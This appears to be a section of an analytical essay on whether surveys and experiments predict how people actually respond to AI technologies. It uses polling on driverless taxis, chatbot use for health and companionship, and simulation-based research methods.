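A vote on a future AI law meets about three of the five conditions, while a purchase fully meets none. Both fail on experience and information, because nobody has yet lived with the technology or knows what it will cost or how well it will work. Researchers can't fix either problem by writing a better vignette. The hiring study also shows that answers may not predict behaviour even when most of the conditions are met.

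The time between a survey and the real decision is a further difficulty. The Swiss survey came ten years after the votes and still matched the effects found in them, but Swiss parties had campaigned on immigration for years and voters knew the issue well. Many people have no settled view about AI that does not exist yet, and the technology will change before they have to decide.

Vignette experiments are therefore most promising for forecasting effects on political support. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey on AI regulation resembles the best Swiss design in that respondents compared two options side by side, and voters give up little by supporting a law. Their finding that people prefer rules aimed at safety is a more credible forecast than any estimate of how many people would vote for a particular law. But respondents weren't told about costs or which parties were in favour, as voters would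 be in a real campaign.

Forecasts of what people will buy have much less support. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that regulation could put off buyers of driverless cars. They based this warning on answers that meet none of the five conditions in full, so the answers are not a reliable estimate of lost sales.

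## What happened to opinion once driverless taxis arrived?

When Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed Americans about driverless cars in 2015, the public could not buy or hail one. By September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered driverless taxi rides in 14 American cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Passengers took 1.53 million Waymo rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Driverless taxis are the clearest case of an imagined AI that became an ordinary service, and pollsters have followed opinion about them closely.

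### Riders and everyone else

Most Americans have still never ridden in a driverless car. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports results from Pew's February 2026 survey about AI. Of those surveyed, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one, and 7% said extremely or very comfortable. Among the 5% who had taken a ride, 40% said extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of people who hadn't.

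Pew's figures don't establish that a ride wins people over, because 40% of 5% is only 2% of adults, and all of them could have come from the 7% who are very comfortable anyway. The table applies those figures to 1,000 adults and counts the few who weren't sure as people who haven't ridden.

| | Have ridden | Have not ridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very comfortable | 20 | 48 | 68 |
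| Less comfortable or not sure | 30 | 902 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The table would be the same whether riding made people more comfortable, comfortable people were more likely to ride, or both. If riding changed nobody's mind, 68 people were very comfortable from the start, and 20 of them (29%) took a ride, compared with 30 of the other 932 (3%). If riders instead started out like everyone else, only two or three of the 50 were very comfortable beforehand, and riding persuaded 17 or 18 more.

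For the first account to hold, comfortable people must be about nine times as likely as others to take a ride. Riding rates differ that much between age groups. In a University of Texas survey of 8,567 adults from February and March 2026, 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. The rate was 18.1% for people with graduate degrees and 3.1% for those with some college or an associate degree. Younger and more educated people were also more comfortable with the cars.

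In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report that 72% of riders in this survey would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. They write that experience "strongly shapes attitudes". It may, but the survey measured comfort only after some people had chosen to ride, so the riders may have been more comfortable to begin with.

Comparing places has the same weakness. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis*, by Kothari, describes a survey of more than 3,000 people in which 52% of those living in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. But Waymo chooses where to operate and has an obvious reason to start in cities where people are likely to welcome it. A single survey also can't show that people are warming up to robotaxis, because measuring a change in opinion requires surveys from at least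 two dates.

Some people who say they have ridden in a driverless car are probably counting cars from Tesla and other carmakers that steer themselves while a human supervises. The share who said they had ridden in one was 5% in the Pew survey and 7% in the Texas survey, but about one in ten in a Gallup poll, according to Gizmodo. When only 5% of a sample are riders, a few such misunderstandings can noticeably change the results for riders.

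### San Francisco changes its mind

Polls of a whole city avoid much of this problem, because they include residents who would never get into a driverless taxi. San Francisco has the best series. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls on whether fully driverless vehicles should be allowed to carry passengers on the city's roads. In September 2023, 44% of voters were in favour and 51% were against. By July 2025, 67% were in favour and 29% were against, and strong opposition had fallen from 35% to 16%.

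GrowSF, a political advocacy group that endorses candidates, announced the second result under the headline *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025), which is a reason for caution. But the question was worded neutrally, a professional polling firm interviewed the 802 voters in 2025, and the 23-point rise in support is far larger than that poll's 3.5-point margin of error.

A newspaper poll independently supports the direction of the result. In 2026, the *San Francisco Chronicle* asked 1,077 registered voters about self-driving cars. According to its article, which Mass Transit republished, 42% called them a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. Progressives were the exception, with 25% positive and 30% negative.

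The 67% and 42% estimates of support in San Francisco are compatible if many people who told GrowSF that they "somewhat support" the cars have mixed feelings about them. As in Bigman and Gray's experiment, adding a middle answer changes the headline figure. A politician who relied on the 67% might overestimate how many voters would defend the cars after a serious accident.

When GrowSF ran its first poll, Waymo and Cruise, a General Motors company, were already running driverless cars in the city, and a narrow majority opposed them. The poll therefore doesn't show what people thought before the cars arrived. Opinion improved during the service's second and third years on the streets, after a bad start.

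### A smaller shift across the country

National opinion has moved in the same direction but remains negative. The polling firm YouGov put the same questions to 1,164 American citizens in September 2025 and to 1,112 others in May 2026. The table combines YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) and *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support driverless taxis in their own town | 24% | 31% |
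| Oppose them | 58% | 51% |
| Have ridden in a driverless car | 3% | 4% |
| Believe driverless taxis already operate in their town | 12% | 19% |
| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than one with an average driver | 7% | 7% |
| Think widespread use would increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
| See technical malfunctions as a disadvantage | 65% | 59% |
| See job losses as a disadvantage | 60% | 59% |

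With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a 7-point rise in support. Riding the taxis can't explain most of that rise, because the share of riders grew by only about one point. Even if every new rider had switched from opposition to support, support would have risen by only about one point.

Opinion in cities still waiting for a service looks more like San Francisco's in 2023. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) found in June that 29% of Londoners supported driverless taxis in the city and 42% opposed them. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that residents would accept tests of Waymo's cars only with a human behind the wheel. These polls are useful baselines, because much more favourable answers to the same questions two years after a launch would suggest that the change in San Francisco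 was less peculiar to that city.

### Before and after a first ride

Questioning the same people before and after a ride is the most direct way to find out whether riding changes minds. SAE International, an engineering association, did this at public demonstrations in Los Angeles, Detroit and Florida between November 2017 and April 2019. WardsAuto reports that 82% of the 1,395 participants were already enthusiastic about self-driving cars before their ride, and nearly 10% reported more enthusiasm afterwards.

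The 82% reflects selection, since only 32% of YouGov's national sample in May 2026 were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars. People who volunteer for a demonstration have little room to become more enthusiastic, so the modest change may understate how much a ride would change a sceptic's view. But participants also talked to experts and used interactive displays, which could have raised their enthusiasm without a ride. WardsAuto mentions no comparison group and doesn't say how many people became less enthusiastic.

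Individual stories suggest that a ride can change a nervous person's mind. In Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo*, one reader expected a panic attack on the highway but felt safe, and another said a first ride went much better than expected. However, both chose to ride and to write to a news site about it, so they may not be typical of nervous people.

An experiment could settle whether access to driverless taxis changes people's opinion of them. When Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, tens of thousands of people had signed up, and the company let them in gradually. If it admitted people by lottery, researchers could survey those admitted and those still waiting, and any difference would be due to access. The result would apply only to people keen enough to sign up. To learn about everyone else, researchers would have to offer free rides to a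 random half of a sample of the general public and compare the two halves, including those who turned the offer down.

### What could explain the shift

Selection probably accounts for much of the gap between riders and non-riders, but it can't easily explain a citywide change. The makeup of San Francisco's electorate would have had to change a great deal in less than two years.

Exposure is a more plausible explanation if it includes seeing the cars and hearing about them from friends. In the YouGov polls, support and the share of people who believed that driverless taxis operated in their town both rose by 7 points, but the match is probably a coincidence. For presence alone to explain the rise in support, everyone newly exposed would have had to become a supporter, and some of them must have been supporters already. San Francisco's voters had also had plenty of exposure by September 2023,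 when most of those with an opinion were opposed.

Supporters themselves tend to explain their support by the cars' safety record. When GrowSF asked 539 supporters for their reasons in their own words, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers and 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 6.0 collisions per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact however minor, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable state data.

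But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and GrowSF didn't ask opponents this question. Nationally, support rose and the share who expected the cars to cause more deaths and injuries fell, but the share who considered a driverless car safer than an average driver stayed at 7%. Perhaps some people came to support the cars once they stopped seeing them as dangerous, without coming to believe that they drive better than humans.

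The service also changed. GrowSF says that high-profile incidents, particularly those involving Cruise, contributed to the scepticism in 2023. Cruise later withdrew from the business, so voters in 2025 were mostly judging Waymo. The 2023 poll also came at the height of the dispute, a month after California's regulator let both companies expand over city officials' objections. Some of the recovery in opinion may reflect the end of an unusually bad period.

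Better service and growing familiarity together seem the most likely explanation for the change in opinion in San Francisco, but because both happened at once, the data can't show how much each contributed. GrowSF suggested familiarity, reliability and safety, among other causes, but did not test them. To separate these effects, researchers would need to poll the same people repeatedly in many cities, some with a new service and some without one yet.

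### Many rides, few riders

A driverless taxi company can grow fast even when most people don't expect to use it. Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) reports that 56% of Americans said in July 2025 that they were unlikely to try a service such as Waymo. But a small share of the population can take more than a million rides a month. If each customer took four rides in September 2026, about 380,000 people, or roughly 1% of California's population, would have taken every Waymo trip in the state.

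Ridership also responds quickly to the quality of the service. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026. Californians took about 315,000 rides a week in June and 288,000 in July and August, then 357,000 in September as freeway trips returned. Hubbard cautions that the data can't prove the cause, but attitudes to driverless cars probably didn't sour and recover that fast.

The early dilemma studies couldn't have forecast these numbers, partly because they were about a different product. Bonnefon and colleagues found a gap between what people approved of as citizens and what they would buy, but their participants were considering a car to own. Driverless cars arrived as taxis, whose passengers pay for one trip and care about the fare, the wait and the route. Nobody offers them a choice between a car that protects its passengers and one that minimises casualties.

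### Real robotaxis, imagined trips

A study from Wuhan, China, shows how hard it is to avoid hypothetical questions even after a service exists. The technology company Baidu runs driverless taxis there on a large scale, at fares well below those of ordinary taxis. *From Trial to Deployment* (Cai and Wang, 2026) aimed to study real robotaxis instead of imagined ones. Its abstract describes 336 responses "from actual users", but its breakdown of the sample shows that only 60% had ever used the service.

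They also measured adoption by stated preferences rather than actual use. Respondents read descriptions of ten trips in the city and, for each one, ranked a robotaxi, an ordinary taxi or ride-hailing car, public transport and a private car. In one example, a 4.7-kilometre trip took 19 minutes and cost 10.42 yuan by robotaxi, compared with 18 minutes and 12 yuan by taxi. A person's adoption score was the number of trips for which they ranked the robotaxi first. About half of respondents did so for at least five trips.

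These hypothetical questions are much better than those of 2015, because the fares and journey times came from real apps and maps and most respondents knew what the ride was like. But respondents could rank a robotaxi first without having to take one, and Cai and Wang did not compare the rankings with anyone's actual trips.

The study's main conclusion is also weak. Cai and Wang report that cost sensitivity and the intention to use robotaxis were the strongest predictors of adoption. But the t-values for these effects, which compare each estimate with its uncertainty, were 0.44 and 0.42, and researchers normally look for about 2 to distinguish an effect from zero. The label "cost sensitivity" is also misleading, because people who would keep using robotaxis even at the price of a taxi scored higher on it.

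The survey's plain percentages may be more useful to a city. Only 36% of respondents agreed that they would keep using robotaxis frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of traditional taxis, and 34% disagreed. Cai and Wang recruited part of their sample at robotaxi pick-up points. Ride-hailing drivers, who saw the service as a competitor, often refused to take part, so people with a strong reason to dislike it are probably underrepresented.

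### What researchers asked and what cities argued about

The *Chronicle*'s account of San Francisco's disputes over robotaxis describes residents' complaints that the cars blocked emergency vehicles, parked in bike lanes and added to traffic. It doesn't mention crash dilemmas. During a power cut one December, hundreds of Waymos got stuck in intersections because the traffic lights were out. In 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a creek.

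Empty cars are another mundane problem. Hubbard reports that Waymo drove 47.9% of its California miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026.

Jobs have become one of the main disputes over driverless taxis, and unions lobby for tighter restrictions on the cars. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo is responsible. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, job losses and technical malfunctions tied as the disadvantage people named most often. Concern about jobs had barely changed since September, while concern about malfunctions had fallen.

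An opinion poll had found this concern years earlier by asking about it directly, without a vignette. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of a Pew survey in which about 85% of respondents expected drivers to lose their jobs if driverless cars became widespread. The university publicised the result as a new national study, but Pew had collected the answers in November 2021.

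Cities and states have also fought over who gets to regulate driverless taxis. In August 2023, California's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco, despite repeated requests from city officials to slow down (Ionescu, 2023, *California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns*). *Driverless AV Experience in San Francisco* (Velez, 2023), a presentation by the city's transportation planners, listed the powers of each level of government and noted that local authorities had none over driverless vehicles specifically. Vignette experiments about which pedestrian a car should spare would not have helped settle this dispute.

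Concern about data is harder to judge. Only 17% of Londoners surveyed said they would trust driverless taxi companies with their personal data. But when all respondents could pick up to three main concerns, 7% chose privacy, compared with 25% who chose job losses and 48% who chose the car's ability to handle unexpected situations. People may distrust companies with their data but worry much more about other things.

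There is also evidence against the critics who called the dilemmas a distraction, although all this seems to support them. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 Americans to divide 100 points among ten challenges according to how important it was to overcome each one before they would adopt a driverless car. The choice between harming a passenger and harming a pedestrian received the most points, 13.8 on average. Bad weather got 12.1, liability for harm 9.6 and data privacy 8.2. In a second study, Gill asked 672 Canadian students about risk instead of importance, and the dilemma again came first.

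Gill argues that people judge such risks by how dreadful the outcome feels and largely ignore how unlikely it is. If so, telling the public that the dilemmas almost never happen won't reassure them. That is a reasonable reply to engineers who dismiss the subject, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An equal split would have given every challenge 10 points, so the dilemma's lead was modest. Participants had also just read about the dilemmas and the other challenges in detail, and had to answer questions about them correctly before going on. Some may have given the dilemma points because it was the item that most plainly mentioned harm to a passenger.

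The choice of items matters even more. Gill's participants rated the loss of drivers' jobs in an earlier task, but it was not among the ten challenges they divided points among. Neither task included blocked emergency vehicles or local control. The survey could therefore show that the dilemma mattered more than nine other issues, but not that it mattered more than the issues that later divided cities.

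The later polls have the opposite gap. Neither YouGov's list of disadvantages nor the London list of concerns included whom a car should hit, so nobody could choose it. For a fairer comparison, pollsters could ask opponents of driverless taxis to explain their objections in their own words before showing them any list.

Defenders of the dilemmas, including Bonnefon, also argue that a milder version of the problem comes up all the time on the road. A car that leaves more room for a cyclist may move closer to the traffic on its other side, which shifts a little risk from one person to another. On this view, the dilemma studies were about something real that the public rarely notices. But the studies presented it as a choice between certain deaths, so a regulator can't learn from their results how much extra passenger risk people would accept to protect a cyclist.

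People who have come to trust the cars still want public control over them. In the Texas survey, riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport. Three in four respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and riders and non-riders were equally likely to think so. In a June 2026 poll described by Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, Texans supported self-driving vehicles in principle but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In YouGov's May poll, 71% of Americans wanted more regulation of driverless cars. Bonnefon and colleagues' respondents had tended to oppose regulation, but they were considering a rule that would have required their own car to sacrifice them.

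## Does the use of chatbots contradict what people say about AI?

Chatbots have spread much further than driverless taxis. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that 51% of American adults used one in June 2026. In August 2024, only 33% said they had ever used one, and that question also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up. Meanwhile, surveys and experiments have kept finding that people are wary of AI, so readers may doubt that people mean what they say.

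Chatbot use contradicts what people say about AI only if the answers and the behaviour concern the same people, product and decision. If any of these differ, the contradiction may be only apparent. Comparisons involving medical advice, companionship and personal data vary considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that people resist medical AI. It reports ten studies about medical services, from skin cancer screening to heart surgery, that either a human or a machine could provide. Participants were less likely to use the automated service than a comparable human one, and they would pay more to switch from the machine to the human than to switch the other way. Some of the choices were real, so hypothetical bias can't explain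 the whole result.

One of the ten was a conjoint experiment. Participants chose among three providers, each of which was human or robotic, was accurate 81%, 84% or 87% of the time, and cost $20, $40 or $60. The analysis gave each attribute a utility, a measure of how much it adds to an option's appeal. Being robotic had an average utility of −29.8, compared with 26.5 for accuracy and −2.2 for cost. The standard deviation for being robotic was 52. If that is the spread among participants and their utilities follow a bell curve, about 28% preferred the robot at equal accuracy and price.

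Critics pointed out that participants had preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had claimed only that people prefer a human "all else equal", and that better performance or a lower price can outweigh this preference.

When people turn to a chatbot, all else is rarely equal. In a February and March 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 65% said a major reason was wanting a quick answer, 19% being unable to afford to see a provider, and 18% having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. A later poll by KFF (2026) found that the share using AI for health at least monthly had risen from 17%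 to 29% in two years, though the other 71% still did so only occasionally or never.

KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Longoni and colleagues tested something similar in their ninth study and found that the reluctance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. The most common way of using chatbots for health therefore fits the 2019 findings.

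The remaining 42%, or about 12% of all adults, did not follow up. Some used a chatbot instead of seeing a doctor, which is the decision Longoni and colleagues studied. Others may have asked about a sore throat they would never have taken to a doctor. For some, the alternative was no advice at all, so a vignette that compares a machine with an available human doctor doesn't describe their situation. Among people who had used AI for health, 38% of those under 30 named the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 or over.

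A survey by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) seems to show a plainer contradiction. In January 2026, 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their health care, down from 52% in 2024, yet 51% had reportedly used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional. The 51% is probably a share of people who use AI. It is very unlikely to be a share of all adults, because *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) puts the share of adults who use AI for health at only 34%, close to KFF's figure.

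Openness fell while use was rising, possibly because the two questions concern different products. "AI as part of your care" suggests software that a hospital or doctor applies to a patient, while people choose when to ask a chatbot and can ignore its answer. Control seems to matter to patients. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found that 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used in their care, and 81% thought a provider should tell them when AI makes a diagnosis.

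Only 16% of patients said a provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. But in an American Medical Association survey described by Healthcare Dive, 72% of doctors reported at least one use of AI in their practice. Their patients may have received AI-assisted care without choosing it, so the spread of AI in clinics is weak evidence of what patients prefer.

### Friends made of software

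To find out whether people misjudge AI friends, researchers would have to ask them how they expect to feel after a few weeks with one, then ask how they feel when those weeks are over. Polls allow only a rougher comparison. In its June survey, Pew Research Center asked American adults whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support with loneliness, and 39% said hurt, 19% said help, and 27% weren't sure.

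Many young people use chatbots for company anyway. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. But Pew asked Americans of all ages about the effect on other people, while Gallup asked young people in many countries about themselves. Even if both surveys had covered the same population, the 39% who see harm and the 33% who have used AI as a companion could be entirely different people.

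Gallup's results are more useful for testing the idea that people turn to AI because they have nobody else. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI companions. Even if all of the 7% without a strong friendship used AI companions, at least 26% of respondents used them and had a strong friendship. That is nearly four in five companion users. Some of them may still have been lonely, or may have had no friend available late at night.

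The evidence on outcomes doesn't show whether the 39% are right. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that lonely people may be the ones who seek it out. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium. The researchers also cautioned against comparing these ratings with those of human friendships, because people may expect different things from a chatbot. Someone who gave a medium rating could have been pleased or disappointed, depending on what they had expected.

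The word "companion" adds to the confusion. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who go online use AI for emotional or social purposes. In KFF's March report, only 9% of adults had talked through mental health concerns with AI as they would with a companion. A survey from the Christian ministry Young Life, reported in Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), found that most young people with an AI companion find the AI easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. This is a weak comparison, because most people have at least one relative they would rather not confide in.

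### Worrying about privacy and uploading the test results

Medical data allow a much better comparison, because KFF asked the same people about both worry and behaviour. Of all adults, 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of personal medical information that people give to AI tools. Among those who had used AI for health, 41% had uploaded information such as test results or doctor's notes. The people who had uploaded such information make up 13% of all adults, and 65% of them said they were concerned about privacy.

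So most people who uploaded medical data did so despite some concern. But concern still went with uploading less. The concerned uploaders are 65% of 13%, or about 8.5% of all adults, which leaves about 4.5% who uploaded without concern. Then:

share of concerned adults who uploaded = 8.5 / 77 ≈ 11%

share of other adults who uploaded = 4.5 / 23 ≈ 20%

Concerned people were roughly half as likely to have uploaded anything, which suggests that stated concern has some connection with what people do. This doesn't prove that worry held them back, since older people, for example, may both worry more and use chatbots less.

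People can also be concerned about something and still do it, as when they worry about an operation but have it because they expect it to help. Only a quarter of the uploaders were "very" concerned. In the Pew survey that Kikuchi and colleagues describe, 42% of people who used chatbots for health would be "somewhat comfortable" sharing personal health information with one. Someone who is somewhat comfortable could just as truthfully say they were somewhat concerned, so a pollster's choice of word can make the public look relaxed or anxious.

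Privacy can also mean privacy from other people. In KFF's poll, 36% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. They may trust a company with their records no more than anyone else does, but still prefer telling a machine about a rash to telling a person. Longoni and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that many people might prefer an algorithm for stigmatised conditions such as sexually transmitted diseases. A survey question about "privacy" won't capture this preference unless it specifies privacy from whom.

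This gap is the reverse of the one Kmetty and Stefkovics found in Hungary, where many people who said they would share social media data never did. Donating the data took several steps and mainly helped researchers, whereas pasting a test result into a chatbot takes seconds and gives the user an explanation. In both cases, convenience seems to have mattered more than the survey answers suggested.

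The table shows how closely each pair of measures matches.

| Stated view and behaviour | Same people? | Same product? | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to use medical AI (Longoni and colleagues); asking chatbots about health (KFF) | No | No | Rarely |
| Belief that chatbots hurt lonely users (Pew Research Center); use of AI companions (Gallup) | No | Roughly | No |
| Concern about medical data given to AI; uploading such data (both KFF) | Yes | Yes | Partly |

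Only the last comparison could have shown a person acting against their stated view, and even that view was a worry rather than a promise about what they would do.

### Using AI while wanting it to slow down

The gap between people's use of AI and their opinion of it is widest when they are asked about AI as a whole. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers and to keeping AI under human control.

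Some people must both use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast. If 64% of adults hold that view and 51% use chatbots, the two shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults, or nearly three in ten chatbot users, belong to both groups. The true overlap is probably larger and could be as high as 51% of adults. The two figures come from different polls taken three months apart.

One reading is that these people's worry was shallow. Somebody who uses a chatbot every day gives up time, and perhaps personal data, while telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast requires no sacrifice. Many people have no settled view about AI, and opposition to unfamiliar machines can fade, as it did with San Francisco's driverless taxis. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. If using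 AI caused that difference, much of the distrust came from unfamiliarity. But people who already trusted chatbots were probably also more willing to try them.

A bigger difficulty with this reading is that a choice reveals only how someone ranks the options they have. An employee who uses an AI assistant because their company requires it shows that they prefer using it to losing the job. A patient who uses a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor shows that they prefer its advice to none. In a Gallup survey from late 2025 reported by HealthDay (2026), 14% of people who had recently used AI for health information said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and another 27% said they didn't want to pay for one. The first group had little choice, and the second might choose differently if a visit cost less. Still, these reasons explain only part of the medical use, because many more people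 cite speed.

People can also enjoy a product and want the law to restrain it, just as drivers can support speed limits without being hypocrites. The AP-NORC question was about the pace of AI as a whole, which no individual can slow by giving up chatbots.

An invented example shows how everyone could use AI and everyone could sincerely want less of it. Suppose 1,000 people can each use a chatbot, which brings the user a benefit b of 10 points. Each person's use also costs every one of the 1,000, including the user, c = 0.02 points, perhaps by speeding up job losses. For one person deciding alone:

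gain from using it = b − c = 10 − 0.02 = 9.98

If all 1,000 use it, each person ends up with:

b − 1,000 × c = 10 − 20 = −10

All 1,000 people would use the chatbot, and all 1,000 would be better off voting for a rule that stopped everyone from using it. If the loss to each person were 0.005 points instead, universal use would leave everyone 5 points better off, and the same rule would be a mistake. Usage would be 100% in both cases, so adoption figures can't show whether a public rule is a good idea or whether users want one. The social dilemma that Bonnefon and colleagues described for driverless cars has the same structure.

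This doesn't make the poll answers a better guide in general. AP-NORC's respondents didn't have to say what they would give up for slower development, such as a better medical chatbot next year. They could also rate every government aim as important without choosing between them. Support for a rule might shrink if people had to consider what they would lose under it.

Which evidence deserves more weight depends on the policy decision. Usage figures are far better than a vignette from 2019 for estimating how many people would lose something they value if a health chatbot closed. But usage figures can't show whether doctors should have to disclose their use of AI, because patients who don't know about it can't choose a doctor on that basis. The 81% who want to know when AI makes a diagnosis are more relevant to that decision, regardless of how many of them also ask a chatbot about their symptoms.

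### Evidence that would separate the readings

The three explanations for high use alongside high concern make different predictions, and researchers could test most of them.

| Test | If the worry was shallow | If people use AI but want rules | If people lack alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people about regulation before and after they start using chatbots | Support falls | Support holds | No clear prediction |
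| Offer some users free, quick advice from a human | Use barely changes | Use barely changes | Use drops |
| Let users vote on a binding limit that would also apply to them | They reject it | Many accept it | Depends on what replaces the AI |

For the first test, researchers should give free chatbot access to a random half of a group of non-users. Otherwise, the people who start using chatbots may already have been growing less worried for some other reason. Researchers should ask about both the product and the rules for it, because someone may come to trust a chatbot's answers while still wanting an outside body to inspect it.

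The second test is the most practical for medicine. A health insurer could offer a random half of its members a free line to a nurse with almost no waiting time, then compare how often each half asks chatbots about health. If members offered the line used chatbots almost as often as the others, cost and access would be poor explanations for that use. A company could make an AI assistant optional for some randomly chosen teams and see how many people kept using it.

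A binding vote is harder to arrange, but a company could let its staff decide by secret ballot whether to limit AI tools for everyone. To keep the ballot secret, it would compare votes with usage records only for groups, such as heavy and light users. If most heavy users voted for the limit, their use of the tools would not have revealed their opinion of it.

In the meantime, existing surveys offer some evidence that worry about AI is more than empty talk, because it predicts who uses chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned. The behaviour of that 21% looks the most inconsistent, and a pollster could start by asking them why they use chatbots.

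## Do more realistic simulations give better forecasts?

When people have to imagine a machine they have never used, their answers don't reliably predict what they will do once it arrives. Researchers could instead build a convincing imitation of the machine and watch how people treat it. Rahwan and colleagues make the fullest case for this method, which they call "science fiction science". It places people in controlled simulations of a possible future and measures what they think and do.

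Rahwan and colleagues give the dispute over genetically modified food as an example of what early research might have prevented, though they concede that nobody can know whether experiments would have changed the outcome. In the 1990s, companies and regulators didn't foresee the public's objections, and the resulting mistrust has lasted about 30 years.

### Three threats to a forecast

The results of an ordinary experiment tend to become less reliable as the world changes. Researchers studying a future technology hope their results will become more reliable, because there is nothing for the results to match until the technology arrives. Rahwan and colleagues describe three threats to this prospective validity.

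Participants may not react as real users will, since people often mispredict their own feelings even about familiar situations. The technology may differ from the researchers' description, as it did in the nanotechnology surveys. Society may also change after the study. For example, the COVID-19 pandemic made people more accepting of care robots, so a 2019 survey would probably have underestimated later support.

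Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic simulations mostly help with the first threat, that participants may not react as future users would. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability is 0.6 that participants react like future users, 0.5 that the description of the technology is right, and 0.7 that society stays similar enough. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. A perfect simulation would raise the first probability to 1, but the chance that all three hold would rise only to 0.35.

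### From a paragraph to a mock Mars base

Rahwan and colleagues rank the methods by how closely each imitates the future.

| What participants get | Example |
|---|---|
| A text | A survey question about the risks of nanotechnology |
| A picture | The Moral Machine |
| Virtual or augmented reality | A driverless-car dilemma seen through a headset |
| A staged encounter | A robot boss whose orders people can obey or refuse |
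| A full environment | The Mars Desert Research Station, where crews live as if on Mars |

Mock apps are moderately realistic. In one experiment, people used an app that claimed to give recommendations from an AI chocolatier. The robot boss was also partly fake. It blinked and moved its neck by itself, but experimenters watching through cameras controlled what it decided and said.

In this kind of staging, a hidden person can play a machine as clever as a person, but can't play a much cleverer one without rigging the task. A written vignette can describe a machine of any ability, which is one reason researchers use vignettes, the least realistic method, to study the most extreme machines.

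Realism can also bias forecasts. Readers of a vignette about "a robot manager" picture many different robots, whereas everyone who meets a staged robot sees the same face and hears the same voice. The answers of people who meet the staged robot will vary less, but if real robot managers turn out to be different, those answers may all be wrong in the same direction. Rahwan and colleagues warn that an elaborate simulation may also create demand effects by conveying the experimenters' vision of the future.

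### Which futures are close enough to study

Since no simulation can remove the other two threats, Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose topics where those threats are smaller. They suggest technologies that have reached at least level 4, a small-scale prototype, on NASA's nine-level readiness scale. The technology's effects should appear quickly. For example, an experiment can measure whether people accept parents choosing an embryo's traits, but not the stigma that might later attach to the traits parents avoid. The technology should also have a moderate impact, like that of text messaging or credit cards, because people can't easily picture how they would behave in a world where everything has changed.

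AI as a whole fails that last test, so Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying narrower uses of it, such as self-driving or medical triage.

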